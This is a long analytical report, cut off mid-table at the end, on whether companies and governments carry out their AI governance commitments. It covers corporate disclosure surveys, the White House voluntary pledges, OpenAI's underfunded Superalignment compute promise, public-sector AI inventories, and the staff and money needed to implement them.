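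The foundation gave more places to sectors where AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, and within each sector it favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. It aimed for about 60 percent of companies to come from developed markets. A language model read each company's public documents and filled in a questionnaire, recording an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

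| What companies reported | Share of the 2,972 |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Being able to trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Following a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
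| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

One graphic in the report shows 28.7 percent of companies following a framework, but the text uses 13 percent throughout and describes nearly nine in ten as having no such commitment.

The figures fall steadily from measures a board can approve in one meeting to measures that need continuous work. A model register is the closest corporate equivalent of an AI inventory, and only about 80 companies reported having one. Without such a list, a company can't easily check which systems its principles cover. Only 28.7 percent of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment also reported a human oversight policy. That is about 240 companies, or 8 percent of the sample.

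The 31 percent of companies with a governance team or resource may overstate the staff available. Among those companies, the most common choice, at 11 percent, was the data protection officer, a corporate version of the dual-hatted officer who already had a full set of duties under privacy law. The foundation considers this workable for smaller teams if the company trains the officer and formally redefines the job, but its data don't show how many companies did either.

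Laws seem to influence these commitments more than voluntary standards do. Among companies that cited a framework, 53 percent named the European Union's AI Act, and nearly half of those companies were based outside the EU. Only 12 percent named the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The foundation sees this as a case for mandatory reporting. The figures give that case some support, but a company that sells in Europe may cite the AI Act only because it has to comply with it.

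These numbers measure what companies say in public, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. A company that carries out careful assessments and keeps them private, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, looks the same as one that does none. Companies also get credit for claiming to have a governance team, even if the team has no time to do anything. The language model may also have misread some documents, and spot checks on a tenth of the sample would not catch every mistake.

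Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 16.4 percent reported having independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6 percent of the smallest companies. The foundation points out that large companies have more money, specialists and staff time. They also publish longer reports and face more questions from investors, so some of the difference may only be in disclosure.

An earlier round covered 1,000 companies, of which 48 percent had an AI strategy or guidelines, according to Thomson Reuters. The later figure is lower, but the data don't yet support a trend because the later sample was three times as large and included different companies.

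### Staff with responsibility but little authority

Large surveys can count teams but can't show what happens when a team objects to a product. Interviews with the people doing the work are better for that, although the best-known interviews are now several years old.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners in industry, mainly at major companies that build or use AI. They asked which parts of a company's structure and culture helped responsible AI work, which got in the way, and what the practitioners wanted instead. The researchers worked at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found. They therefore probably understood how such companies operate, but they were less independent of the industry than university researchers would be.

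*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study by Ali and colleagues, found companies whose policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Ethics workers had little formal power, so they relied on persuasion and personal influence in organisations that prioritised products and their performance metrics. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for the work one colleague at a time. Workers who raised objections could put their own positions at risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

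An interview study can explain how this happens but not how often. Frustrated people may also be more willing to talk. Both studies predate most of the growth in published AI policies, so companies may since have given their teams more power.

The newer surveys show that many companies now report a committee or a responsible person, but not whether that person has time set aside for the work or can delay a launch. Only 15.4 percent of companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's sample said they could trace a system's ethical impacts to someone responsible, which suggests that clear lines of authority remain uncommon. A study of pledges to the White House looked for evidence of authority more directly.

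### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), report the models' limitations and empower their trust and safety teams. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

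Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

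The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum's members are mostly very large companies and include most of the first signatories, so the gap doesn't show that membership improved their conduct.

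The average is probably a little high. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Anthropic, for example, got four of its 24 points this way. Every company also got a point for sharing information through a forum, because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

Security for model weights had the lowest score, but the paper gives two averages for it, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed results give it full marks. Disclosure was poor by either figure, but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some of the signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

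One indicator, on empowering trust and safety teams, directly concerns staff and money. To earn the point, a company had to identify its team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection did. Both had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Both therefore earned the point by showing that their teams had authority, rather than by publishing a budget.

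Adobe had described an AI ethics engineering team that it set up about four years earlier, but it failed on this indicator because it had not shown that the team had any power. Amazon described training its employees on fairness and privacy, but also failed. Anthropic said that speeding up safety work was a company-wide goal, but the researchers found no evidence about a trust and safety team. OpenAI failed too, despite having the highest overall score. The findings cover only what companies disclosed, so any of the 14 could have had a well-staffed team that it did not describe.

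Companies sometimes rated themselves higher than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but had not specified that these covered its AI systems. Both disagreements arose partly because the pledges were vague enough for a company to reasonably believe it had kept them.

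Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, commitments that suit each company's business, and a public progress report, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already publishes a page listing its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the actions were adequate.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, the month of the first White House pledges, OpenAI made a promise that looked much easier to check than those were. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control future AI systems more capable than people. The company promised this work a fifth of the compute it had obtained by then, to be used over four years. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips, and AI researchers can't run large experiments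 without it.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, within a year of the announcement, after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. The team got a much smaller share in OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budget, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

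The team did some of its planned work, including a published experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. A person familiar with the team said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but another said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

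Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker in 2026 that it had received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

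In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in the summer of 2024 that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

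The 2023 announcement offered the compute for solving a research problem, called the new team the company's main bet, and said that many teams would contribute, so the company has a point that work elsewhere could count towards the total. But the announcement was about controlling AI systems more capable than people, which is narrower than safety in general. Testing a current chatbot for harmful answers, for example, is safety work but wouldn't obviously qualify.

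The schedule was just as loose. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, so that it owed 20 units by July 2027. One person told Kahn that the team never learned which of several schedules applied:

| Reading of the promise | Share in each of the first three years | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 units | 5 units |
| Most of it at the end | 1 or 2 units | 14 to 17 units |
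| 20 percent every year | 20 units | 20 units |

The reported 1 to 2 percent would be well behind schedule if OpenAI owed equal shares each year, but on schedule if it could leave most of the compute until the end. This comparison is rough because the reported share may refer to all of OpenAI's compute when it disbanded the team, which was probably growing, rather than the amount it held in July 2023. The four years are not over, and it is unclear how much compute OpenAI has since given to work that fits the promise.

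The available evidence suggests that the team's work was partly funded. It had about 25 staff, some compute and a published result, but far fewer resources than readers of the announcement would have expected. The large figure still had some value to OpenAI. Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool" for researchers.

California's AI inventory also got less money than its first estimate, but both figures are in public documents. For OpenAI, the public had only a headline percentage, with no later budget to compare it with. The shortfall came out because current and former employees spoke anonymously. Some feared for their jobs, and others feared losing shares they had already earned, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from people who criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing it. In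 its reply to the senators, the company said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

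## Why commitments go unfinished

Funding can explain only part of why AI commitments go unfinished. OpenAI put a figure on its safety promise, but its safety team still ran short of computing power. Federal agencies, with almost no new money, filed most of the plans the White House wanted in 2024. Officials, auditors and researchers have also blamed too few staff or skills, vague definitions, weak powers to compel or verify, and incentives that punish honest reporting. In some cases, leaders may have lost interest or the commitment may not have been worth carrying out.

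### Ten public duties compared

Governments publish enough about their AI duties for a rough test of these explanations, but companies mostly do not. The table covers ten duties from six governments. The last four columns show the results of the four tests, and "unknown" means outsiders can't tell.

| Duty | Funding | Named owner | Central checking | Sanction | Filed on time | Complete | Accurate | Changed a decision |
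|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inventories, 2020–22 | Unclear | Patchy | None known | None known | Under half of large agencies | No | No | Unknown |
| Federal compliance plans, 2024 | Largely unfunded | Chief AI Officer | Of filing, not content | None known | Most large agencies | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Federal safeguards, 2025–26 | Varies | Chief AI Officer | Inspectors in a few agencies | Stop using the system | Mixed | Mixed | Doubtful | Possibly |
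| California inventory, first round | Partly funded | Department of Technology | None | None | Yes | Hardly applies | No | No |
| California inventory, second round | No known new money | Department of Technology | Interviews with agencies that declared a system | None | Late | Partly | Partly | None known |
| New York State inventory | Unclear | State technology office | None | None known | Yes | No | Probably not | None known |
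| New York City list of agency tools | Some staff | City technology office | None | None known | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| San Francisco inventory | Partly funded | Chief information officer | Form review and yearly letter | Public hearing | Partly | No | Unknown | None known |
| San Diego surveillance reviews | Partly funded | One programme manager | Board and council | Loss of the tool | No | Partly | Unknown | Yes |
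| New York City hiring-software law | Unfunded at adoption | Consumer agency | Mostly complaints | Daily fines | Few employers | Unknown | Doubtful | One employer known |

Funding varies too little across the ten duties to test whether it explains which ones go unfinished, since on the public evidence none was fully funded. The partly funded ones include both California's empty list and San Diego's reviews, which ended with the council suspending its plate readers. Researchers would learn more from one adequately staffed inventory than from several more understaffed ones.

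Only the federal inventories of 2020–22 lacked a consistent owner, and they had one of the worst filing rates. Having an owner probably helps get documents filed, but it does little for accuracy, since the same department ran both of California's rounds and got a wrong answer in the first.

Sanctions are the factor most closely associated with changed decisions, and the kind of sanction seems to matter. Federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks safeguards, and San Diego's departments need the council's approval to keep a tool, so either can lose a system if its review is unfinished. New York City's fines on employers had much less effect because the consumer agency looked only at companies that had already published an audit.

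Ten cases are too few to show which of these factors causes which outcome. Even with only two possible values each, the four explanatory columns would make 16 combinations, more than the table has rows. Three of the rows come from one government and two from another, so the cases within each group share laws, leaders and habits. The duties also differ in difficulty, and the results depend on who happened to check, so a state with fewer reporters would have fewer known errors.

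A single agency can also account for most of the change in a government's total. Das and colleagues compared agencies' answers to four required questions about the same AI uses in 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89 percent of the answers that newly appeared, and another accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. Someone who saw only the totals might attribute these changes to a White House rule when they came mostly from two agencies.

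### Two comparisons that separate money from other causes

Federal agencies at least doubled their filing rate in 2024 before any new money could reach them, so new money did not cause the increase. The White House had also changed several other things at once. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggests publicity as another possible cause, because it saw more agencies meet their obligations after it published a tracker in December 2022. The institute was judging its own work, and some of those agencies may just have been late, but the timing fits. The 2024 increase doesn't show which of these causes was responsible or whether the filings were accurate.

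California produced its better list after the one year for which funding was requested. Interviews by the California Department of Technology can explain the fuller entries and the six withdrawals, but not the new admissions, because about 165 agencies answered "no" without an interview. Press coverage is the likelier reason for the new admissions.

Money does not guarantee results either. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), a founding work on how policies are carried out, follows a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. The government set aside about $23 million for public works but had spent only about $3 million three years later. Few people opposed the programme, but it stalled because it needed about 70 agreements among officials and businesses, any of which could cause delay. If each agreement had a 95 percent chance of going through, the chance of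 all 70 going through would be less than 3 percent.

Federal agencies may have improved at filing before they improved at safeguards because safeguards need more people to agree. Suppose a compliance plan needs agreement from five people, and an impact assessment needs it from twenty, including lawyers, the vendor and an independent reviewer. If each person independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, 77 percent of the plans would get through but only 36 percent of the assessments.

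The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats each agreement as independent and allows only one attempt at it. Elinor Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, pointed out that officials try again after a refusal and settle several points in one bargain. San Diego's police did something similar when they covered many drone models with what appears to be one impact report.

### Too few staff or skills

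Some failures clearly result from a lack of staff. The IRS stopped its quality reviews after losing most of its AI governance team. Lawrence and colleagues cite an older parallel. Bolton, Potter and Thrower analysed 22,000 regulations reviewed by a White House office and found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads made it harder for presidents to advance their priority rules. According to FedScoop, the small federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC said in its 2025 compliance plan that its funding and staffing pressures went beyond its AI work.

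Skills are scarcer than staff time. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of new machine-learning PhD graduates went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent went into government. The skills shortage also affects the people who use AI systems. Das and colleagues found that federal agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five of their high-impact uses.

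A shortage of staff is the weakest explanation where the task was small. It explains missing assessments much better than it explains a false answer of "none". To answer correctly, California's corrections department needed only one employee who knew that it scored prisoners with COMPAS. New York City's consumer agency had a workbook for checking bias audits and didn't use it.

### Vague definitions

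Winkley (2023), in *City Wants to Fix Law That Brought Oversight to San Diego’s Surveillance*, reported that San Diego departments struggled to work out which of their technologies the city's surveillance ordinance covered. The same confusion arose in New York State, where two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether a tool affects the public, and at the Treasury, which complained that federal guidance on what counts as AI kept changing.

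California's second report added a new ambiguity about which systems the law covers. The Department of Technology noted that the statute names six areas of serious effect but omits others that state systems might touch, such as tax. That could mean that tax systems fall outside the law, or that the list is incomplete. The department then accepted two systems in areas outside the six, unemployment insurance and cannabis licensing, so an official at the tax board would have trouble knowing what to declare.

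Clearer wording wouldn't have fixed the worst omissions, such as COMPAS in California and the facial recognition system at New York's motor vehicles department, because these systems are large and well known. Vague definitions better explain disputes over whether a law covers borderline cases.

### Verification and the price of honesty

Verification seems to have mattered more than the power to force departments to reply, which officials often complain they lack. Nearly every California agency answered the first survey without the threat of a penalty, while San Francisco got entries from few departments even though it could summon their heads.

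The central offices did least on verification. New York State's law tells agencies to submit their information at least 60 days before the list appears on 30 December, according to Justia's *2025 New York Laws* (2025). That leaves two months in which someone could compare the returns with contract records, as Zou did from outside. The law also lets the state redact details from the public version, and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez blames Governor Kathy Hochul for weakening its transparency provisions before signing it. In California's first report, which listed no high-risk systems, the California Department of Technology named fraud detection as something automated systems do well, but it did not ask about the employment department's well-known history of using such a system.

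An agency that reports its AI systems truthfully also takes on work that a silent one avoids. Suppose a department needs ten working days to describe a system. If it answers "none" instead, it has a 5 percent chance of being discovered and then spending forty days answering questions. Silence therefore takes two days of work on average, so a manager who cares only about workload stays silent. If checks raise the chance of discovery to 30 percent, silence takes twelve days on average, and declaring the system becomes less work. Funding could have the same effect. If it paid for central staff to write the description, leaving the department with one day's work, declaring the system would take less work than silence even with few checks.

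Few officials make this calculation explicitly, and many false answers are probably careless. But the incentive is the same in nearly every case in the table. Officials mostly questioned agencies and employers that had already disclosed something. Das and colleagues found that 44 of the 272 AI uses that agencies classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 were outside the high-impact category in 2025. For most of the 44, agencies gave no reason or only a template sentence. Some of those changes were surely correct, but the agencies gave readers little information to check them.

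The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because society expects a respectable organisation to have them. To keep working as before, they separate these formal structures from daily practice and avoid close inspection. The paper is theoretical and offers no empirical test, but its argument fits inventories that a central office publishes without validating.

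Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to study responses to US civil rights law. Employers responded to the vague, weakly enforced law by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written rules. Over time, these signs can come to define compliance. Many of the 2024 federal plans look similar, because they named an AI governance body without explaining how it would achieve its aims.

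A position created mainly for show, such as a Chief AI Officer, could still become useful, but probably only with time and some authority. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, a study of 708 private workplaces over three decades, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) found that making particular staff or committees responsible for diversity increased the share of women and Black employees in management more than training managers about bias did.

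### Lost attention

New York City's approach to AI has changed with each of its last three mayors, and each change gives staff a reason to wait and see. Bill de Blasio created a post for managing algorithms and published an AI strategy, and Eric Adams published an AI action plan. Under Zohran Mamdani, the city's technology office has produced no vision or new guidance of its own, City & State reported in September 2026.

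San Diego's review board depended on the mayor to fill its seats. By July 2024 it had too few members to hold a meeting, according to KPBS's *San Diego’s surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024), and privacy advocates blamed Mayor Todd Gloria. The White House Office of Management and Budget also missed a deadline. Congress had required it to issue guidance on AI by October 2021, and GAO was still recommending in December 2023 that it do so. The office issued the memo in March 2024.

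The effect of leaders' attention is hard to isolate because leaders who care about a duty also tend to staff it, check it and talk about it in public. A rise in filing after a new order could come from any of these. A change of leader doesn't always end a duty, since the federal inventories kept growing under a new president.

### Unfunded mandates in other fields

Governments imposed unfunded duties on one another long before they began regulating AI. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 required state and local bodies with 50 or more employees to write plans, due in 1992, for removing physical barriers. Local governments have often called the law an unfunded mandate. *Are Communities in the United States Planning for Pedestrians with Disabilities?* (Eisenberg et al., 2020) looked for such plans from 401 governments and found 54, of which seven met the minimum criteria.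 Some governments may have had plans they did not publish, a problem researchers also face with AI inventories.

Governments do carry out expensive mandates when someone enforces them, but they may cut other programmes to do so. In *Government Decision-Making and the Incidence of Federal Mandates*, Katherine Baicker (2001) found that when Congress made states spend more on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, they funded it largely by cutting other welfare spending. Medicaid is a partly funded mandate, since the federal government pays at least half, and it involves far larger sums than an AI inventory. Still, the finding suggests that analysts who call the cost of a duty "absorbed" should ask which other work the staff will drop.

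Money also affects how officials classify things. Julie Berry Cullen's *The Impact of Fiscal Incentives on Student Disability Rates* (2003) found that when the extra revenue Texas schools received for a disabled student rose by 10 percent, the share of students they classified as disabled rose by about 2 percent. The federal high-impact label brings work and no money, so agencies have an incentive not to apply it. Cullen's result makes it reasonable to suspect that agencies have relabelled AI systems to avoid work, though it doesn't prove that they have.

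### The case for starting without money

Supporters of an unfunded policy can argue that a weak first version is better than none, and some examples support them. California's empty list gave reporters an official statement to challenge, and a more accurate list followed. The federal inventories grew about fivefold in two years, and agencies left fewer required answers blank. New York City budgeted for six posts after several failed attempts to regulate its own algorithms.

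In the successful cases, the duty recurred every year and people outside the agency read the result. Barrier-removal plans had less of both advantages, and after nearly three decades most of the places that Eisenberg and colleagues searched still had not produced one. A first version can also do harm before a second replaces it. A California legislator who relied on the 2025 report would have read that no state agency used high-risk software, and might have dropped a bill that prisoners or benefit claimants needed.

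### Duties worth dropping

Some reporting duties may also go undone because nobody needs them. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, tested this with Stanford's RegLab, which built an AI tool to search the city's codes for required reports. The tool found 528, according to his office's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), up from roughly 177 in 2000. The city could amend 488 of them without changing its charter or a voter-approved measure.

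After consulting departments, Chiu proposed deleting 140 reports and consolidating another 34 or making them less frequent. One of the 140 concerned zones for newspaper racks, all of which the city had already removed. Chiu proposed no changes to the other 64 percent, including reports that served a continuing purpose or that the city had only recently begun to require.

RegLab's director, Daniel Ho, also co-authored both Stanford studies of federal AI compliance. Cutting pointless reporting requirements can make it easier to meet useful ones. Staff who no longer have to report on newspaper racks have more time for an AI inventory, and officials who see many pointless deadlines missed may start to miss useful ones too.

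Chiu's office looked for reporting requirements that departments no longer carried out, that duplicated others, or that had lost their purpose. The first reason for dropping a report is sensible for newspaper racks but would need more care if the city applied it to AI. Departments could end a duty by ignoring it for long enough, and the implementation gap would disappear without anyone doing the work. The departments that write the reports also helped choose which ones to cut, though they know best which ones have no readers.

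The ordinance that followed in July 2026 ran to 362 pages. The supervisors passed it 7 to 4, two weeks after several of them and the board's clerk said it was too broad to follow, according to Mission Local (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to understand the changes. She agreed with their substance but voted against the bill because of the process. During the delay, supervisors restored some reports, including those on domestic violence data and sexual harassment.

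They kept a change that moved the city's audit of its surveillance technology from every year to every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that the frequency of the audits was crucial to civil liberties. San Diego's experience supports her objection. Its council approved police license plate readers in December 2025 and suspended them 11 months later, at the next annual review. On a five-year schedule, the council would have had no fixed date to reconsider them until 2030.

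San Diego narrowed its surveillance law in 2024. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera accepted that the law needed some "common sense" changes, KPBS reported, but voted against the package because it also exempted software that makes approved tools more powerful.

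## How much staff and money implementation takes

No study appears to establish a minimum budget or headcount for carrying out an AI commitment. Such a study would need many organisations with the same duty but different numbers of staff, and someone independent to check their work. Auditors and reporters have checked a few public bodies, but those bodies rarely publish how many hours they spent.

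The available evidence is indirect and consists of budget lines, job advertisements, published results and estimates that analysts wrote before a vote. It gives a fair idea of what an employee costs and what small teams have produced, but it can't show that a team of a given size is enough.

### What one employee costs

| Post | Budget year or date | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager for San Diego's surveillance reviews | 2022 | $162,000 |
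| AI and privacy analyst, San José | 2025-26 | $164,506 |
| Average of nine proposed AI posts, Connecticut | 2023 | About $173,000 |
| Inventory staff, California Department of Technology | 2023 | $274,000 |
| Data governance lead, San José | 2025-26 | $302,114 |

The Connecticut average comes from the state Office of Fiscal Analysis' fiscal note, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), and includes benefits at about 43 percent of pay. The City of San José's job posting, *AI and Privacy Analyst I/II* (2025), advertises a salary of up to $123,330 a year, so with benefits the post costs the city at least a third more than the salary.

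Federal agencies typically requested $270,000 for a Chief AI Officer's office, which would pay for about one and a half analysts at San José's rate.

### Connecticut's nine posts

In March 2023 Connecticut's legislature was considering a bill that would have created two AI officers, one in the governor's budget and policy office and one in the Department of Administrative Services. The state's analysts expected the two offices to need nine new staff, a $250,000 online AI portal, and consultants. They estimated the total cost at about $1.46 million in the first year and $2.15 million a year after that.

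Less than seven weeks later, an amendment replaced the whole bill. The new version required the Department of Administrative Services to list and assess the AI systems that state agencies use, and the courts to do the same for theirs. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis now expected the inventories and assessments to cost nothing for two years "due to a lack of systems using artificial intelligence". The only definite cost was a one-time $100,000 for consultants to help write policies. The amendment also narrowed the bill, so the two estimates don't cover the same work.

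Both notes also treated a panel's time as free. The analysts wrote that the working group in the final version would cost nothing because its members had the necessary expertise. Expertise makes the work faster, but it still takes time from the members' other jobs.

The bill became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 23-16* (2023), which required the first inventory by the end of that year. The State of Connecticut now lists 28 systems, including Microsoft Office. The estimate of zero therefore depended on how many systems the state had, which nobody had yet counted, and the definition was broad enough to include office software.

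Every entry in the inventory is marked "Yes" for whether the system had an impact assessment before the state began using it, but none includes the findings. The "Yes" is hard to believe for Microsoft Office and Teams, which the state had probably used for years before the law required assessments.

Another column records whether a system makes, informs or materially supports a decision. Only CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity product, is marked "Yes". The systems marked "No" include software that looks for fraud in claims to the treasurer's office and an engine that scores students' test answers for teachers to accept or override, though both plainly inform decisions.

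The analysts estimated that the inventory and assessments were cost-neutral when the legislature adopted them. It is unclear whether legislators appropriated the $100,000 for policies or whether the department has since received any staff positions. The resulting table is filled in, but some of its answers are doubtful, as one might expect from a duty without dedicated staff. But California also got wrong answers to a partly funded survey, so the doubtful answers don't prove that a lack of money was the problem.

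### Temporary posts in San José

San José, a California city with about a million residents and 7,000 employees, has kept an AI inventory since January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024). According to the City of San José's review of its own governance, the inventory process starts with staff checking every technology purchase and doing a quick risk analysis of each proposal. If the risk is medium or high, they write an impact assessment. Approved systems that affect the public go on a public register, and staff keep monitoring the high-risk ones. One office in the Information Technology Department was responsible for this process, with help from a working group and an advisory task force.

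In the same review, the city graded itself on 72 items in NIST's voluntary risk management framework, using 1 for no action yet, 2 for early progress, and 3 for fully operational. It averaged 2.8 for understanding the context and risks of its systems, 2.3 for both governing and managing them, and 1.7 for measuring the risks. The city explained that many of the measurement items are about building models, while it buys most of its AI.

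The city also found that it had no formal AI policy, too little staff education, no formal way for users to report problems, and no full procedure for testing systems already in use. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 1.7.12* has since filled the first gap. The other three are harder to close because the work takes staff time every year, and testing also takes technical skill. Staff called the review itself "overly tedious and time-consuming" and gave nearly identical answers to several overlapping items.

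San José said it would look for budget requests to address the gaps in 2024-25. The City of San José's *Information Technology Department* lists eleven changes to the department's budget that year, only one of which named AI. It was a one-time $100,000 for the Government AI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José founded in 2023. StateTech's *San Jose Approves Its First AI Budget Allocation* (2024) quoted a city spokesperson saying the money would help San José keep leading the coalition.

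The purpose stated in the budget is instead to lay the groundwork for a "Civic Sandbox" in which departments would try out new technology with entrepreneurs and academics. The money may have served both aims, but a budget line named for a governance body can largely pay for using more technology.

The same budget also extended a manager's post in the city's data equity programme for one year, at $243,694. In 2025-26 the City of San José proposed making that post permanent, with duties that include carrying out the data governance policy. It proposed continuing the AI and privacy analyst post only until June 2026. According to the City of San José's *AI and Privacy Senior Analyst*, a more senior job was funded until the same date.

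If the city filled all three posts, it had three people working on AI governance, each of whom also had other duties. The analyst's advertised duties included building machine-learning models, working with university researchers, teaching classes and speaking at public events. Someone with those duties will probably check the register only when work is quiet. By comparison, the department's cybersecurity office had seven posts.

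San José's programme is partly funded, and its funding has been fragile. ArcaMax reported that in April 2026 the city had a $56 million deficit and a targeted hiring freeze. It is unclear whether the temporary posts survived the summer. A very small team has kept the city's inventory going for several years. Nobody outside the city seems to have compared the inventory with the city's contracts, so its accuracy is unknown.

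### Seattle's unspent fund

Seattle has a larger governance structure, which its chief privacy officer, Ginger Armbruster, described in the Seattle Community Technology Advisory Board's *November 18, 2025 Meeting* (2025). Her division includes a Responsible AI team, a privacy review team, and other staff who handle data security standards, digital equity and public records. Seattle's AI governance is therefore at least partly funded, though the division's headcount is unclear. The privacy staff played a key role in writing the city's first generative AI policy in 2023, more than two years before it had an AI Officer.

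The Seattle Information Technology Department's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) sets out how a request to test an AI tool moves through the city:

1. A department submits a form describing the problem, the expected value and how the proposal complies with city policy.
2. Specialists convened by the AI Officer consider whether AI is the right approach and whether the city already owns something that would do the job.
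3. A group of senior officials from the mayor's office, the budget office and the main departments decides whether the pilot can go ahead.
4. Staff review its architecture, security and privacy before the pilot starts.
5. The department evaluates the results, and officials decide whether to expand the tool.

Each step takes several people's time, and the city had to create much of this process before it could use the money. In late 2025 the council approved $400,000 for AI pilots in a year-end budget bill, which left little time to spend it. The department could not spend any of it that year because the senior group was still working out its procedures and the first AI Officer did not start until December. The department planned to ask the council to carry the money into 2026.

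The council also put $750,000 in the 2026 budget for an AI permitting tool. In the same budget, the city cut $65,000 from a citywide privacy training contract. These two amounts are too few to show what Seattle spends on oversight, but they suggest legislators found it easier to pay for tools than for training people to use them safely.

The council asked for the quarterly report in 2025, and the department delivered it on time, on 1 April 2026. The report lists 22 approved AI products in active use, five more on the way, seven that the city no longer uses and six under review. It has no category for products that reviewers refused, so readers can't tell from the totals whether the review ever blocked one.

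The pilots are better evidence on the fourth test, whether the work changed a decision. Of eight completed pilots, the city chose to expand three, ended four and had yet to decide on one. The city may have ended those four because they were risky or because they weren't useful.

A dedicated team has given Seattle a fuller process than San José's, but its list of AI also has gaps. The department counts only software that is primarily AI, which leaves out AI features inside other products. It acknowledges that the city does not yet have the tools to see and control AI embedded in its existing software. The report also lists one paused pilot in its summary but five paused or cancelled pilots in its table.

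The staffing of San Francisco's Emerging Technologies division, which runs the city's 22-question AI inventory, is harder to judge because the City and County of San Francisco's *Responsible Use of AI in City Government* does not give the division's size. The division also instructs employees to add the AI tools they use to the inventory.

### A staffing formula

A simple calculation is more useful than copying another city's headcount, because it shows which assumption matters most:

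**People needed = (systems × hours per inventory entry + high-risk systems × hours per assessment + hours for repeat reviews + hours for coordination) ÷ productive hours per person**

Suppose a city has 20 departments and 60 AI systems, of which 12 are high-risk. Every number of hours below is an assumption:

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entries | 60 systems at 8 hours each | 480 |
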